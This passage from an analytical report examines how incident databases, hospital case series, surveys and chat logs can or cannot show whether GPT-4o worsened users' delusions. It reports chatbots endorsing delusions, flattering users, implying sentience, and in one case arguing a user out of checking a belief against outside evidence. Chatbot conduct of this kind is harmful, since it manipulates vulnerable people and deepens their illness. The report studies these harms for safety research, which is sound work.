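For self-driving cars, researchers can compare news coverage with a better source, California's compulsory reports. Companies testing these vehicles on the state's public roads must report every collision within ten days and the miles driven each year. Abraham and colleagues compared AIID's 75 self-driving incidents, drawn from 565 media and other reports between 2014 and early 2025, with the compulsory reports from January 2019 onwards.

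The series barely moved together. Monthly counts peaked at 4 incidents in AIID and 22 collisions in the state data. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Shifting one series by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues also used each series to sort the months into phases such as "rapid expansion". The two sets of phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

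This is a severe result, but the two series measured slightly different things. Minor scrapes must be reported to the state but rarely make the news, so AIID might track serious crashes better than it tracks collisions in general. Its series also included a few incidents outside California, and with so few incidents a month, chance has a large effect. These caveats still don't make monthly media counts a good measure of overall risk.

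Abraham and colleagues used miles driven as the missing denominator for December 2020 to November 2024. AIID's raw count was almost flat over those years, while incidents per million miles fell. They conclude that growth in driving, rather than worsening safety, accounted for the number of incidents. But the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274, meaning that a trend at least this large would appear about 27% of the time if the true rate were constant). The incident counts also came from AIID, so the apparent fall could reflect journalists losing interest in minor robotaxi incidents.

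Abraham and colleagues had more success by reading the reports for signs of changes in deployment, such as the robotaxi company Cruise's arrival in California and its withdrawal in 2023. They assumed that developers rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that changes in the number of incidents mostly reflect changes in miles driven. That assumption isn't safe for ChatGPT, because OpenAI released an update in April 2025 that made the model worse.

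No one is required to report deepfakes, so one analysis adjusted for Google searches for the word "deepfake" to try to remove the effect of publicity. But harmful deepfakes also cause people to search for the word, so this adjustment could remove real incidents along with the publicity. Adjusting for searches about "ChatGPT psychosis" could have the same problem.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates

ChatGPT has no equivalent of California's mileage reports, and the closest public substitute is the set of estimates that OpenAI released in October 2025. Besides the 0.07% of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, the company estimated that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people.

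Most of the users OpenAI flagged could be false positives. Suppose 1 user in 10,000 is psychotic or manic, and the detector flags every such user but also wrongly flags 6 in 10,000 others. The measured prevalence would be 0.07%, and six out of seven flagged users would be false alarms. OpenAI had not explained exactly how it identified these users, according to a WIRED article archived by the AI Incident Database.

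A comparison with GPT-4o would require running the same detector on conversations from a period such as June 2025. OpenAI warned that its methods would keep changing and that future measurements might not be comparable with past ones.

### Estimating harmful conversations in 2024 and 2025

Mengesha and colleagues used the 0.15% figure to estimate whether chatbots became more or less harmful per at-risk conversation. They began with this question: among conversations in which US users sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, in how many did the chatbot encourage those thoughts, or fail to discourage them, in each calendar year? The question follows their SORT template (subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe). An inadequate reply counts as harm here, whether or not anyone was hurt.

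Next, the researchers looked for a lower bound in the databases. A language model found two matching AIID entries for 2024, both individual suicides, and twelve for 2025, then estimated how many harmful conversations each entry represented. These estimates totaled 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two composite entries, one of them about OpenAI's estimate of users with suicidal thoughts. The other ten entries for 2025 were six individual cases, three safety tests and another composite. AIM had 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and composites, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

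To estimate exposure, they started from ChatGPT's weekly users, which grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. They assumed that 18% of these users were in the US and scaled up to include other chatbots, using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. This gave 34 million weekly US users at the start and 243 million at the end. They then assumed that 0.15% of these people had an at-risk conversation each week, which made about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

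They estimated harm by multiplying the number of at-risk conversations each month by an assumed share of undesired replies, taken from OpenAI's test scores for its models. The share was 60% through July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 divided by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-risk conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Conversations with undesired replies (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
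| Harm per exposure | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

Harm per exposure therefore fell by about 44%. The paper gives the ratio as "3/1.7 = 0.55", which inverts the fraction. The rounded figures give 1.7/3 = 0.57, and the totals give 0.56.

Mengesha and colleagues call this combination of rising exposure and falling harm per exposure "Mitigating". To test this classification, they assumed that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges. "Mitigating" received a weight of 58.6%, and "Escalating", in which both exposure and harm per exposure rise, received 9.8%. The remaining 31.6% was "Unclassifiable".

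### Where the 44% fall comes from

The table's 2024 figure for harm per exposure, 0.60, is an assumption, because the researchers applied a 60% failure rate to every at-risk conversation that year. The 2025 figure is an average of 60%, 20% and 8%, weighted by how many people were using chatbots each month. The calculation shows what OpenAI's test scores would imply if they held for all traffic, so it provides no separate evidence that chatbots became safer.

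There is good reason to doubt that the scores hold for all traffic. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and said that the error rates did not represent average use. If only one at-risk conversation in ten were as difficult as those in the test, and GPT-4o failed in 60% of the difficult ones but 1% of the rest, its overall failure rate would be 6.9%. The number of harmful conversations in 2024 would then be about 276,000 instead of 2.4 million. The trend could also be wrong, since the models may not have improved equally on difficult and ordinary conversations.

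The calculation also assigns ChatGPT's scores to every other chatbot, even though ChatGPT's share of traffic had fallen to about 60% by the end of 2025. If ChatGPT improved as assumed but its rivals kept giving undesired replies 60% of the time, the fall in harm per exposure shrinks from 44% to somewhat over a quarter. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and note that companion apps such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers, may behave quite differently.

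A more serious problem for the dispute over GPT-4o is that the 60% rate starts in January 2024, four months before OpenAI released the model. The researchers had no scores for earlier models, so they used GPT-4o's. Their method could not have shown that GPT-4o was worse than its predecessor, because it gave both the same score. It also could not detect the April 2025 update, since comparing whole years misses a spike that later reverses, as Mengesha and colleagues note.

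The exposure estimate uses OpenAI's 0.15% figure, measured in late 2025, for both years. If people had become more willing to confide in chatbots by then, the true figure for 2024 would be lower, and exposure would have grown by more than a factor of three. A model might also increase the number of at-risk conversations, if its replies deepen users' despair and more of them mention suicide as a result. Dividing by that number then hides some of the harm, just as dividing by hours can.

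The 58.6% weight comes from ranges that the researchers estimated roughly, and they say they have no formal way to set those ranges. The weight does not account for any of this uncertainty about the method.

The individual cases provide a rough check, since they do not depend on OpenAI's scores. They tripled in both databases, from two to six in AIID and from one to three in AIM, which matches the estimated growth in exposure. If the reporting rate stayed constant, harm per exposure was flat, and if publicity increased reporting, harm per exposure fell. But the counts are so small that a change from two to six is statistically compatible with anything from a halving of the underlying number to a thirtyfold rise. The two databases also use many of the same news stories, so their agreement adds little evidence.

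Exposure should still be estimated separately. The AIID has six times as many entries on this subject in 2025 as in 2024, but exposure also grew enormously, so the increase alone is not evidence that chatbots became more dangerous.

### A method that needs no denominator

Drug regulators have long faced the same problem. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects, but regulators often do not know how many people took the drug. One solution is to compare the kinds of harm reported for each drug. If liver damage makes up a much larger share of the reports for one drug than for others, regulators investigate. The usual measure for this comparison is the reporting odds ratio.

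Here is an invented example with chatbots. Other harms might include leaked private data or bad financial advice.

| | Reports of delusions | Reports of other harms |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 30 | 70 |
| All other chatbots | 50 | 350 |

For chatbot A, the odds that a report concerns delusions are 30 to 70. For the others they are 50 to 350. The reporting odds ratio is the first divided by the second:

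(30 ÷ 70) ÷ (50 ÷ 350) = 3

The ratio of delusion reports to reports of other harms is three times as high for A as for the other chatbots. The 95% confidence interval for that factor is about 1.8 to 5.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The number of users drops out of the calculation. To see why, let N(A) be chatbot A's exposure, h(A, D) its rate of delusions per unit of exposure, and s(A, D) the share of those delusions that people report. The number of reports in the top left cell is then N(A) × h(A, D) × s(A, D). The other cells have the same form, with O for other harms and B for the other chatbots. When the four cells are combined, N(A) and N(B) cancel, which leaves

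reporting odds ratio = harm part × reporting part

harm part = h(A, D) × h(B, O) ÷ (h(A, O) × h(B, D))

reporting part = s(A, D) × s(B, O) ÷ (s(A, O) × s(B, D))

Some kinds of publicity also cancel out of the ratio. If journalists take a general interest in chatbot A, reports of all its harms may double. If they take an interest in delusions from any chatbot, both numbers in the first column may double.

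Publicity that links one product to one harm does not cancel out of the ratio. Suppose chatbot A is no more likely than its rivals to cause delusions, and there are 10 reports of them instead of 30. The ratio is (10 ÷ 70) ÷ (50 ÷ 350), or 1. Newspapers then start writing about "chatbot A psychosis". Families who would have said nothing come forward, lawyers look for clients, and reports of delusions from A triple to 30 while the other three cells stay the same. The ratio is now 3. A real threefold excess would produce the same table, and the confidence interval can't distinguish the two cases because it accounts only for chance. Drug-safety researchers call this notoriety bias. The term "ChatGPT psychosis" linked one product to one harm in this way.

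The ratio can mislead even without publicity. If chatbot A caused three times as many harms of every kind as its rivals, its reports would contain the usual mix of harms and the ratio would be 1. Exposure cancels only if it is the same for both columns, which may not be true of chatbots. Someone who confides in a chatbot every night has more opportunity to develop a delusion with its help than someone who uses it to write code. If people use A more for company and its rivals more for work, A will have a higher ratio for delusions even if all the chatbots give equally safe replies.

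### What a database would need

Neither AIID nor AIM could support this analysis for GPT-4o today. They would need one record per affected person, with later articles and lawsuits attached to it, and would have to store trend stories separately. Each record would need to include the exact model version and whether the person chose it or got it by default. It would also need separate dates for the first use, the first symptoms, the injury and the first report, because a single incident date can place a case that developed under one model in the period of the next.

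The database would have to collect cases involving other harms and other chatbots under the same rules, since three of the four cells in the table depend on them. It should also record how each case came to light. An analyst could then compare reports made before the press named the phenomenon with those made afterwards, or exclude cases in which the family came forward after reading about another case.

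How the version was identified matters too. If the version is taken from account logs rather than the family's memory or a journalist's guess, and the cases come from the same period, general publicity about ChatGPT should affect reports about different versions in much the same way and largely cancel when they are compared. Publicity that names GPT-4o would not cancel, especially after August 2025, when the people still using it in ChatGPT had asked for it and knew what it was.

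Even this database would show only whether delusions were unusually common among GPT-4o's reported harms. Calculating harm per exposure would also require monthly counts of at-risk conversations for each version, which only OpenAI could supply. Atherton and McGregor advise researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure and a clear account of coverage bias.

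## Biases in press stories and clinical case series

Incident databases take most of their cases from the news, so they mainly contain harms that somebody first brought to a journalist. Psychiatric records can include cases that never reach the news, because clinicians write notes regardless of press coverage. By October 2026, researchers had published two searches of hospital records and a large set of reports from a support group. All three still depend on who speaks up, what clinicians think to ask and which products people have heard of.

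### Three collections of cases

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) covers notes on 215,712 patients who had received mental health care. The notes came from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and were dated December 2022 to mid-April 2026. The researchers searched them for words related to AI, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and read the remaining notes, which left 73 patients. Of these, 17 had used AI in neutral ways, such as looking up recipes. Another 28 had worked AI into a delusion, but their notes did not show that they had used a chatbot. The last 28 had what the researchers called AI psychosis, meaning that their notes described chatbot use that made the psychosis worse. Clinicians recorded 24 of the AI psychosis cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

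An earlier search by Olsen and colleagues covered 53,974 psychiatric patients in one Danish region from September 2022 to June 2025. They found 181 notes that mentioned a chatbot, and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. Delusions were the main problem for 11 of them. Notes on 32 patients described uses that seemed helpful, such as relieving loneliness.

The third collection is *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, by Hamilton Morrin of King's College London and colleagues. Their 185 reports came through a web form run by the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. Pairs of raters with clinical experience found clear delusions in 102 of the reports. The rest described other problems or gave too little detail to tell.

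| | Vanderbilt | Denmark | Support group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Hospital notes | Hospital notes | Online form |
| Period | December 2022 to April 2026 | September 2022 to June 2025 | August 2025 to February 2026 |
| Screened | 215,712 patients | 53,974 patients | 237 responses |
| Cases | 28 | 38 | 185 |
| Kind of harm | Worse psychosis | Any psychiatric harm | Any harm to mental health |
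| Cases naming ChatGPT | 15 (53.6%) | Not published | 126 (68.1%) |

### Who comes forward

People in the middle of a delusion rarely think they are deluded, so others often have to report it. The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, has heard from chatbot users and especially their relatives since 2023, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. Someone who lives alone and has lost touch with family may never appear in any collection of cases.

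The support group's reports differed depending on who submitted them. Of the 185 reports, 95 came from users and 90 from relatives, friends or partners. Loss of insight was 38 percentage points more common in the second-hand reports, and broken relationships were 29 points more common. ChatGPT accounted for 58% of first-hand reports and 79% of second-hand ones, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Character.AI accounted for 14% of first-hand reports and 2% of second-hand ones. If a larger proportion of the reports had come from users, ChatGPT's overall share would have been lower than 68.1%.

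The form also shaped the answers. Relatives could tick ChatGPT, Replika, Character.AI or JanitorAI, but had to choose "other" and write in any other product, including Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The form asked them whether the person had said that the AI was conscious or alive, and belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme among the delusions. It did not ask about earlier diagnoses, so only 9% of second-hand reports mention a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 55% of first-hand ones. The combined figure of 32% is therefore weak evidence about these people's history, and does not show that the other two thirds had been well before.

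### What evidence survives

Journalists and researchers are more likely to pursue a case that comes with a transcript. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, led by Jared Moore of Stanford, required transcripts because it analysed the messages. This ruled out people who had deleted their chats and families who lacked the password. Moore and colleagues also excluded logs that they could not easily process or that showed no sign of delusions. They knew the model only for logs in structured files of the kind a user can export, not for PDFs or word-processor documents. Products that make it easy to download a full history with model names will therefore be better represented in this kind of research.

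Hospital notes seldom contain transcripts of chatbot conversations. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, points out that some patients disclose their chatbot use but not what they told the chatbot. The clinician then has to judge the chatbot's influence from a summary by someone who may still be unwell.

The same person can also appear in a press story, a support-group report and a chat log. The Human Line Project supplied reports to Morrin's group and chat logs to Moore's. Moore's group also advertised through a Bloomberg feature on chatbot delusions, and journalists referred some of the participants after investigating their stories. Studies can reappear in other collections too. The OECD's incident monitor covers the Danish study in an entry titled *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), which states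 that chatbot use has "directly led" to worsening mental health. The Danish researchers had written that their notes were no evidence of a causal effect.

### Which product people look for, and when

Once newspapers had written about "ChatGPT psychosis", ChatGPT became the product that families, reporters and doctors knew to ask about. The Danish researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten misspellings of each, and for no other product by name. They did so because ChatGPT dominated the market and many Danes seemed to use its name for chatbots in general. But their search would have missed a note that mentioned only Replika, and a note that said "ChatGPT" might have been about another chatbot.

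Clinicians also had to learn to ask patients about chatbots. Danish clinical notes mentioned chatbots more often over time, and Aarhus University's *New research* quotes Østergaard's view that part of the increase was probably due to staff becoming more aware of the technology. He also thinks that most cases still go unrecorded. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, a guide to systematically asking psychiatric patients about chatbots, appeared in September 2026, after all three collections had closed.

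Greater awareness raises the reporting rate, which makes later models look worse. It may also affect which patients appear in case series. Seventeen of Vanderbilt's 28 AI psychosis patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 patients whose AI use was neutral. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. Clinicians may also look harder for a trigger when the illness is new. If a patient has had schizophrenia for ten years, the diagnosis already seems to explain a relapse, so clinicians may not ask about AI use.

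### Whether the symptoms came first

Heavy chatbot use can be a consequence of psychosis. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, the psychiatrist Karthik Sarma describes a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers when a manic episode is starting. The showers are an early sign of mania, not a cause, and long nights with a chatbot could be a similar sign. Drug-safety researchers call this protopathic bias. The first symptoms of an illness lead people to take a drug, which then appears to have caused the illness. Sarma also thinks a chatbot might bring forward or worsen an episode that would have happened anyway. That would still be a harm, but a smaller one than causing the illness.

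Published case reports include people whose symptoms began before they used a chatbot. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a young man who believed he was receiving coded messages from online media before he began spending his evenings using a chatbot.

In most of the Vanderbilt cases, the illness seems to have begun before the chatbot made it worse. The researchers classified 18 of the 28 as "amplifier" cases, in which the chatbot validated distorted ideas and worsened existing symptoms. Only 3 were "catalyst" cases, in which it set off new symptoms in someone previously healthy. However, these labels come from a rating system that nobody has validated clinically, and they are based on notes written for other purposes.

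The support-group reports appear to show the opposite, that chatbot use normally came before symptoms. The median length of use was 12 months and the median length of symptoms was 4 months, but only 64 reports gave a length of use and 84 a length of symptoms. Even with complete data, the comparison would mean little, because by 2025 hundreds of millions of people had been using chatbots for a year or more, and any illness they developed would have come after they started. It would be more useful to know whether a person's use increased sharply before or after the symptoms began, which dated chat logs could show.

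### Checking the Vanderbilt cases against growth

Bergson and colleagues note that the high number of cases after GPT-4o's release in May 2024 coincides with the model's documented sycophancy. But ChatGPT also had far more users by then, so most cases should fall after the release even if the model made no difference. Published user counts give a rough idea of how many later cases to expect from user growth alone.

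Willison reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users for November 2023, Fortune reported 300 million for December 2024, and The Next Web reported 900 million for February 2026. A user-week is one person using ChatGPT in one week. If the number of users grew steadily between these counts and stayed at 900 million until mid-April, the total user-weeks in the Vanderbilt window divide as follows.

| Period | Default model | User-weeks | Share of total |
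|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to 12 May 2024 | Earlier models | 6–8 billion | 10–14% |
| 13 May 2024 to 6 August 2025 | GPT-4o | 23 billion | 38–39% |
| 7 August 2025 to 15 April 2026 | GPT-5 and its successors | 30 billion | 49–51% |

The ranges reflect uncertainty about how many people used ChatGPT in its first year. The lower figure for early use assumes that the number of users rose steadily from zero to 100 million by November 2023, and the higher one assumes 100 million from the start. About 88% of all use (86% to 90%) therefore came after GPT-4o's release. Of Vanderbilt's 28 cases, 24 (85.7%) came after the release. On these figures, growth in use is enough to explain why most of the cases came after it.

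This does not show that GPT-4o was harmless. With only 28 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share runs from 67% to 96%. That interval includes both the share expected if harm per user-week had doubled after May 2024, about 94%, and the share expected if it had halved. It is consistent with changes in harm per user-week ranging from a fall of about 70% to a little more than a tripling.

The split at May 2024 is also the wrong one for judging GPT-4o, because more than half of the later use came after GPT-5 replaced it as the default in August 2025. If harm per user-week and the recording rate had stayed constant, one would expect about 3 of the 28 cases before GPT-4o, 11 while it was the default and 14 afterwards. The paper gives a single figure for everything after May 2024, but a split at August 2025 would be more informative. For instance, if 18 of the 24 later cases came from GPT-4o's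 period and 6 from GPT-5's, harm per user-week would have been nearly four times as high under GPT-4o, assuming that clinicians recorded cases equally well in both periods.

Clinicians were probably becoming more aware of chatbots, which should have pushed the share of late cases above 88%. The share was slightly lower, which might mean that chatbots became less harmful per user, but a difference of less than one case can't support that conclusion. The calculation also applies worldwide ChatGPT figures to patients in Tennessee, 13 of whom had no record of using ChatGPT specifically. And it uses the dates of the notes, which may be months later than the conversations.

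### Checking ChatGPT's share of the reports

Morrin and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's share of their reports, 68.1%, may reflect its market share, which the analytics company Similarweb estimates from website visits. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) gives ChatGPT about 76% of visits to generative AI sites in June 2025, in the middle of the two quarters when most of the dated harms began. PPC Land reports that the share had fallen to 66.8% in mid-December and 64.6% in mid-January, around the time the survey was closing.

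At first sight, ChatGPT's share of reports looks no larger than its share of traffic. With 185 reports, the confidence interval for its share is about 61% to 75%, which includes its winter traffic share and ends just below its June share. Measured against June traffic, ChatGPT attracted about a third fewer reports per visit than its rivals.

But the two percentages cover different products. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* lists Similarweb's shares for ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek, Grok, Copilot and Perplexity. These add up to nearly all of the traffic, so the total can include almost none from companion apps such as Character.AI, which do appear in the support group's reports. A fairer comparison leaves companion apps out of both figures. ChatGPT then has 85% of the mentions, with 126 against a combined 22 for Claude, Gemini, Grok and Copilot.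 That is about 1.8 times as many reports per visit as its rivals if ChatGPT's traffic share is taken as 76%, and about 2.8 times as many if the December share is used.

Whether ChatGPT looks safer or more dangerous than its competitors therefore depends on which of two reasonable denominators is used. The one that makes it look more dangerous is the better match, but that comparison is biased against ChatGPT because the relatives' form had a tick-box for ChatGPT and grouped the other general-purpose assistants under "other". Two thirds of the reports came from North America, whereas the traffic figures are worldwide. Website visits also exclude phone app use and do not measure how long people stay.

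The form recorded which platform people had used, not which model, so neither version of the comparison can single out GPT-4o. Even a well-measured excess for ChatGPT could be due to its memory feature, its users or its fame.

### How many cases coincidence would produce

The base-rate argument needs a measured rate of psychosis. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, combined published studies and estimated 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 22.0 to 31.7. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025 fell ill at that rate, then

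800,000,000 × 26.6 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 213,000 new cases a year

That is about 4,100 a week, with an interval of roughly 3,400 to 4,900. If one family in a thousand contacted a journalist, there would be four new stories a week even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone.

The users are not a random sample of the people in those studies. Psychosis usually starts in early adulthood, so a young user base would raise the figure. Location also matters, and *Treated Incidence of Psychotic Disorders in the Multinational EU-GEI Study* compared rates across 17 areas in six countries. But even at half the pooled rate, there would be over 100,000 new cases a year, hundreds of times as many as the three collections contain together. Several hundred reported cases are therefore not evidence of an excess.

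However, the possibility of coincidence does little to show that chatbots are safe, because so many users would develop psychosis anyway that a large number of extra cases could go unnoticed. If ChatGPT increased its users' risk of psychosis by 5%, it would cause more than 10,000 extra cases a year. That is well within the uncertainty in the background figure, which is about 40,000 cases in either direction.

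### A survey that tried to supply a denominator

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander tried to count cases without relying on victims to come forward. For *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he asked readers to take a survey without telling them its subject. The main question was whether they or any of their family, co-workers or 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. The 4,156 respondents reported 77 cases.

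Alexander assumed that each respondent had about 150 such people, counting 50 relatives and co-workers. That makes 623,400 people and a rate of about 1 in 8,000. Because chatbots had been popular for only about a year, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000. To test the method, he also asked how many people close to the respondents had an identical twin or were called Michael. The survey estimates were 0.3% for twins (the true figure is 0.4%) and 1.2% for Michaels (the true figure is 1.3%).

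These checks suggest that 150 is about the right number of people, but they can't show that respondents know about their friends' delusions as reliably as they know their friends' names. Respondents may miss cases because a friend hides a breakdown, or because they hear about it without learning that a chatbot was involved. They may also report too many cases, because it is tempting to include a striking story about an acquaintance outside the 150.

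Sixty of the cases were described clearly enough to classify and seemed to fit the subject. In 19, the person already had a psychotic illness, and in another 19 they had a major risk factor, such as use of drugs that can induce psychosis. The other 22 people had no known risk factors. Of these, 16 had become only somewhat eccentric and six had become fully psychotic. Alexander based a strict estimate of about 1 in 100,000 a year on those six.

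Even those six could be coincidences. At the rate that Jongsma and colleagues found, about 166 of the 623,400 people would develop psychosis in a year even if AI had no effect. It would not be surprising if six of them had been using a chatbot heavily at the time. If chatbots did cause all six, they would have raised incidence by about 4%, which is too small an increase to detect when the background rate is known only to within about 20%.

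Alexander presented his result as an order-of-magnitude estimate when no other estimate existed, and it is useful as that. It suggests that chatbots were probably not causing new psychosis on a scale that most people would notice among their friends. The estimate covers all chatbots together, so it can't show whether GPT-4o was worse than the rest.

### Why 0.013% and 0.07% cannot be compared

Vanderbilt's 28 patients are 0.013% of the 215,712 who received mental health care. Bergson and colleagues write that this "converges with" OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's figure is more than five times as large, but the larger problem is that it measures a share of users, while Vanderbilt's measures a share of mental health patients.

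OpenAI's figure is a share of everyone who used ChatGPT in a single week, while Vanderbilt's covers more than three years and is a share of psychiatric patients, whether or not they had ever used a chatbot. OpenAI counted anyone whose messages were flagged by an automated system, whether or not ChatGPT had contributed to their condition. Vanderbilt counted only patients who had a diagnosis of psychosis and whose clinician had heard about the chatbot, thought it had made matters worse and written this down.

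If all 215,712 patients had used ChatGPT weekly and OpenAI's system had flagged them at the average rate, it would have flagged about 151 in one week. Bergson and colleagues found 28 in 40 months, even though psychiatric patients would presumably show the signs the system flags more often than average.

The 38 Danish patients are 0.07% of the 53,974 in that study. This matches OpenAI's figure only by coincidence, because the 38 include people with eating disorders and anxiety and were seen over almost three years.

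### What transcripts add

Those who blame GPT-4o can reply that the best evidence is what the chatbot wrote, which case counts leave out. If someone's psychosis merely coincided with their use of ChatGPT, their chat history might consist of recipes and emails, unlike the histories that Moore's group studied.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. A language model checked each message for 28 features. For the average participant, the chatbot endorsed a delusion in 29.4% of its messages, while the participant expressed one in 15.5% of theirs. The chatbot attributed grand significance to the person or their ideas in 37.5% of its messages and implied that it was sentient in 21.2%. One user believed they had invented faster-than-light travel, and the chatbot compared them to Einstein. Another cited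 articles and the opinions of people they knew as evidence that the AI was not sentient. The chatbot dismissed the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because of their discovery.

Coincidence cannot explain that last exchange. The user was checking the belief against outside evidence, as a friend or therapist might have urged, and the chatbot argued them out of checking. This is alarming however many background cases there are, and a database entry that recorded only "ChatGPT" and "delusion" would have omitted it. In an interview with Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, Moore drew the moderate conclusion that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" these episodes.

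The percentages are less reliable than the examples. When human raters checked 20 messages for chatbot endorsement of delusions, they agreed with 9 of the 12 that the language model had flagged. If that rate held across all flagged messages, the true figure would be closer to 22% than 29%, plus some endorsements that the model missed. Chatbots also tend to write longer messages than people do, so each message has more room to contain a delusion. The difference between 29.4% and 15.5% therefore does not show that the chatbot was leading. The researchers also excluded logs without delusions, so there is no comparison group of ordinary users.

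Transcripts also can't show how many of these people would have become ill anyway. A model that agrees with everyone will agree with a person whose illness it is causing and with a person who was already ill and would have got no better without it, and the two transcripts may look the same. When a model endorses delusions more consistently, the case that it is dangerous gets stronger, but each endorsement is weaker evidence that it caused a particular person's illness.

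The logs also don't show that GPT-4o was worse than GPT-5. GPT-4o wrote 81.0% of the messages whose model is known, and GPT-5 wrote 11.8%. But Moore and colleagues collected the logs between September 2025 and January 2026 from people who had already come to harm, so most of the conversations probably took place before GPT-5 was released or soon after. One participant also supplied 31% of all the messages. The researchers say they have too little data to conclude that the two models differ. They also say that GPT-5 continued to show both sycophancy and delusions. One of the 19 participants had used mainly GPT-5.

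## Comparing harm before and after a model change

If GPT-4o was more harmful than the models before and after it, harm among ChatGPT's users should have risen after it became the default in May 2024 and fallen after GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025. Looking for this pattern has an advantage over collecting cases because OpenAI chose the dates and moved almost everyone at once, so vulnerable people had little chance to choose between models. Researchers call such a switch a natural experiment because it changes people's exposure for reasons unrelated to their health. They still have to estimate how much harm there would have been without the switch.

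### Interrupted time series

The simplest estimate comes from the past. In an interrupted time series, the analyst fits a trend to the weeks before the switch and extends it into the weeks after. Let Y(t) be the number of harms in week t, let T be the week of the switch, and let D(t) equal 0 before T and 1 from T onwards. Then

Y(t) = a + b × t + c × D(t) + d × (t − T) × D(t) + noise

The trend before the switch starts at a and rises by b each week. The change in level, c, is the jump at the switch, and the change in slope, d, is the amount added to the weekly rise afterward. The estimated effect k weeks after the switch is c + d × k.

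Suppose harms start at 100 a week and rise by 2 a week until week 50, when a new model arrives. The old trend predicts 200 harms in that week and 220 ten weeks later. If researchers count 220 and 250 instead, then c is 20, d is 1, and the estimated effect in week 60 is 30 harms a week.

The design assumes that the old trend would have continued, but user growth can slow, as ChatGPT's did. Its user numbers rose from 400 million in February 2025 to 700 million in August, so a linear trend would have reached 1 billion in February 2026. The actual figure was 900 million. If harm per user had stayed constant, harms in February 2026 would have been 10% below the trend, and the analyst would wrongly credit GPT-5 with the difference.

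Dividing by the number of users corrects this error, but the estimate still includes the effects of press coverage, new safety features and anything else that changed in the same weeks. This is because the design counts every departure from the trend as an effect of the model change.

### Difference-in-differences

A second group of people can stand in for the missing trend. Difference-in-differences compares the change among people who got the new model (group A) with the change over the same period among people who did not (group B):

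effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

Anything that affects both groups equally, such as the season, cancels out. The design assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the switch, A's harms would have changed by as much as B's did.

The obvious comparison group for ChatGPT users is a rival's users, but the assumption of parallel trends between the two groups is hard to believe. Rivals release new models on their own schedules, and the phrase "ChatGPT psychosis" probably raised reporting for ChatGPT more than for its rivals. Users also move between products. Some of the people with AI companions interviewed for *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) responded to unwelcome changes in ChatGPT by recreating their companions elsewhere. If those people were at high risk, they added to the risk in the comparison group.

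The estimated effect also depends on whether the analyst compares changes by subtracting or dividing. Suppose reported harms rise from 100 to 150 for ChatGPT and from 20 to 30 for a smaller rival. Subtracting the rival's increase from ChatGPT's gives an effect of 50 − 10 = 40 extra harms. But both counts grew by half, so there is no effect on a ratio scale. The analyst has to justify the choice of scale before seeing the results.

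Research on an American crisis line shows how two sensible comparisons can disagree. In July 2022 the US launched 988, a three-digit number for people in a mental health emergency, with new federal money for call centres. *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health* compares states by how many calls their centres had left unanswered before the launch. States with more unanswered calls improved their service more, but their suicide deaths did not detectably fall, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out even modest short-run reductions.

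Another study, covered by Fortune (2026), found fewer suicides than expected from earlier trends. The difference was larger in the ten states where calls to the crisis line had grown most, and there was no similar change in England, which had no comparable line. An expert told Scientific American that states with high uptake may also have been investing more in suicide prevention generally.

Ranking states by their capacity before the launch avoids that objection, since nothing the states did afterwards can affect the ranking. But if 988 saved lives equally in every state, for instance through national publicity, comparing states would miss the benefit. A regional analysis of GPT-4o would have the same advantage, but would also miss any effect that was equal across regions.

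### Staged rollouts

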